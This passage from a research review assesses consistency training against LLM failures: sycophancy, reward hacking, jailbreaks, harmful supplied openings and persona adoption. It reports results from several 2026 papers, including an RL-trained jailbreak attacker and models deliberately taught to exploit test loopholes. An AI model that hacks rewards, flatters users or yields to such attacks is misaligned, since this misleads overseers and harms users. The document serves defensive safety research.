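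Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well without the cue. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 30% of the time with the cue and 60% of the time without it. Training it to answer as if the cue were absent would then double its rate of bad answers when the cue is present.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. They used seven kinds of it in 602 runs on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Some kinds, such as choosing the answer the model is most confident in, don't involve cues.

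| Behaviour taught beforehand | Change after activation version | Change after output version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loopholes in tests (reward hacking) | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Broad misconduct after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The rise in sycophancy under the output version was not statistically significant, but across all seven methods sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already uniform and weakens behaviour that varies. Their sycophantic models praised and agreed in much the same way each time, while the reward-hacking models used many different tricks. This explanation is plausible, but four taught behaviours are not many to generalise from.

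These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, who began with normally trained models and kept only examples where the model answered the clean prompt well. Africa and Mani explain that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the clean prompts too, so the training reproduced the fault. Their comparison of base and instruction-tuned Llama models supports this explanation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models but left it almost unchanged (−0.2) in the instruction-tuned ones.

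The objection therefore mainly sets a condition for using the method, which a developer can meet by checking the clean answers first. A more worrying result for refusals is that the average score on a test of harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 (out of 1) after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Part of the rise may be recovered competence, because the test also scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and a model damaged by its earlier training could have scored near zero without refusing anything. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only before consistency training would have missed the rise.

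### Training on the model's current answers

In the output version, the model learns from a fixed set of good answers and never gets feedback on what it would actually have written in response to the cue. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. Their method starts with two copies of the model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays fixed. The student answers the prompt with the cue. The teacher sees the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The penalty on each token is

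log π_student(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

If the student assigns the word "Sure" a probability of 0.5 in response to a jailbreak, and the teacher, given the plain request, assigns it 0.01, the penalty is ln 50, or about 3.9. If both assign a word the same probability, the penalty is zero. The student generates new answers at every step, so the feedback always applies to its current mistakes.

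When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the three models tested chose that answer 10.9–18.8% of the time before training, 8.7–12.9% after the output version of the training, and 6.7–8.9% after the on-policy version.

The jailbreak test was harder than most because the attacker could adapt. For each trained model, Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to jailbreak it. This attacker then had eight sessions of five attempts at each of 83 new requests.

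| Model | Version | Attack success | Science test (GPQA) | Maths test (MATH-500) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Output | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | On-policy | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Output | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
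| Qwen3-8B | On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Original | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Output | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | On-policy | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

The on-policy version resisted the attacker almost completely. The output version's perfect score on gpt-oss-20b means little, because that model had lost most of its abilities. With the on-policy version, Qwen3-8B lost 19 points on the science test and 22 on the maths test, and all three models became noticeably worse at following instructions, so "minimal" understates the damage. The training set held only 100 disguised harmful requests, and nothing in it rewarded the model for answering a harmless request in a similar disguise.

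The teacher may also give poor feedback in the middle of an answer. It scores each token given the tokens before it, so if its own refusals depend on their first few words, it might also assign a high probability to a harmful continuation once the student has begun by agreeing to the request. The useful feedback would then come mostly at the start of the answer. Han and colleagues did not test supplied openings, which would show whether this matters.

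### Supplied openings and suggested characters

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to several other failures, including supplied openings. It also added two more internal versions, one that matches how the attention heads weight the tokens and one that matches activity inside the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

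The internal versions can't work against a supplied opening. A model reads from left to right, so its activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. The opening comes after the prompt, so the activations on the prompt are the same with or without it, and the penalty is zero from the start. The output version has something to correct, because the opening changes what the model predicts next. Gautam and colleagues trained the model to predict, at each point in a harmful opening, what it would have predicted at the very start of its answer, and added some ordinary refusals to the training data.

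They measured the effect of an opening as the compliance rate with it minus the compliance rate without it. On 50 new requests, the effect was 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B before training, and zero for both afterward. The result resembles that of Qi and colleagues, who taught a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse by training it on harmful answers with refusals spliced in. It also has a similar limit, because 50 requests with one opening each are a weak test when attackers can try a hundred openings on every request.

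Berczi and colleagues (2026) had shown that facts about a character in the prompt can make a model take on that persona without any fine-tuning. Gautam and colleagues tested whether consistency training prevents this. Given 32 harmless biographical facts about a villain or tyrant, a Gemma model with 27 billion weights answered as that character 93% of the time, and its score for how well its answers respected human interests fell from 100 to 11. The output version, trained only on facts about Hitler, reduced the adoption of all 44 characters tested to zero. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. The model had evidently learned not to take on any character suggested by background facts, whether dangerous or not.

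The position of the character facts also mattered. A model trained to stay calm when users rejected its answers was less affected by character facts placed before a question, and its average score on five characters rose from 52.6 to 62.5. When the facts came after the question, its score fell from 77.8 to 48.0.

### Training against one failure and testing the others

If sycophancy, jailbreaks and supplied openings worked through one mechanism, training against any one of them should help with the others. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B. They also included a fourth failure, frustration. When a user rejects a Gemma model's answers up to 20 times without giving a reason, the model's replies start to read as distressed. Another model scored how distressed the replies sounded, from 0 to 10.

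| Trained against | Version | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak measure (ClearHarm) | Frustration score | Effect of supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | MLP | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Output | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | Output | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy ratio is how much a user's wrong suggestion influences the model after training, divided by how much it did before. Lower values are better in that column and in the last two.

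The jailbreak column is harder to interpret because the paper describes it in two contradictory ways. The main text treats the numbers as attack success rates, so training against frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. It explains that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. An appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests the model refused, which would mean the training made the model much safer. The appendix fits better with the paper's summary, which says the internal versions trained against frustration reduce refusals, but only the original data could show which description is correct. If the appendix is right, part of the gain had little to do with frustration, since ordinary instruction training raised refusals to 0.65.

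Training against jailbreaks barely changed the jailbreak measure on either reading (from 0.49 to 0.51), but it more than halved sycophancy. It also lowered the frustration score almost as much as training against frustration did. A general change in the model's manner, perhaps towards the brief and formal style of the refusals it had learned from, would explain these results more simply than a shared cause would. If the training had removed a cause shared by jailbreaks and sycophancy, jailbreaks should have declined too.

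All three kinds of training, even the one against frustration, reduced the effect of supplied openings. This again looks more like a general result of fine-tuning than a sign of a shared cause. The measure may also exaggerate the improvement, because it is the compliance rate with an opening minus the rate without one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model complies with 20% of plain requests and 72% of those with an opening, an effect of 0.52. If training raised the first rate to 38% and left the second at 72%, the effect would fall to 0.34, although openings worked as often as before. The choice of requests changed the effect about as much as training did, since the untrained model scored 0.52 on this set and 0.36 on the other.

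Training without a consistency objective can also make models better at resisting misleading cues, and the transfer table has no control for this effect. In one of Gautam and colleagues' tests, ordinary instruction training raised resistance to wrong suggestions from 65.0% to 74.0%, while training against frustration raised it to 70.8%. Some of that gain came from the model learning to give its answer in a readable format. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on its own answers to prompts without hints, it achieved two thirds of the output version's improvement on the trained hint.

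Training against jailbreaks reduced sycophancy, but training against sycophancy left the jailbreak measure almost unchanged (0.47). The failures may be related in one direction only, but the rows also differ in method, and the output version may simply change a model more broadly than the MLP version does. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues lowered sycophancy by feature injection, refusals barely changed. The instruction-hierarchy training by Guo and colleagues did carry over from harmless conflicts to harmful requests, but only when the system message contained safety rules.

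A lack of transfer is equally hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues already knew of a small set of attention heads through which several kinds of hint affect the answer. After consistency training, resetting those heads still corrected 60–91% of the remaining errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. Yet training against one kind of hint was much less effective against the other five. The training carried over poorly even though these failures share a mechanism, because it weakened one cue's effect on that mechanism without removing the mechanism itself.

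Gautam and colleagues also examined the trained models' activations. The three internal versions changed the activations in similar directions and the output version changed them in a different one, but all four depended on changes in the middle layers. This analysis used only sycophancy questions, on a smaller Gemma model, so it can't show whether two failures have the same source.

A better transfer experiment would use the same version in every row, be repeated on several models, and include a model trained on its own answers without any cue. It would also measure refusals of harmless requests, to distinguish a repaired mechanism from a general increase in reluctance. Even then, showing that both failures share a cause would require evidence from inside the model, such as a set of attention heads or a direction in its activations that is involved in both failures and whose removal stops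 both.
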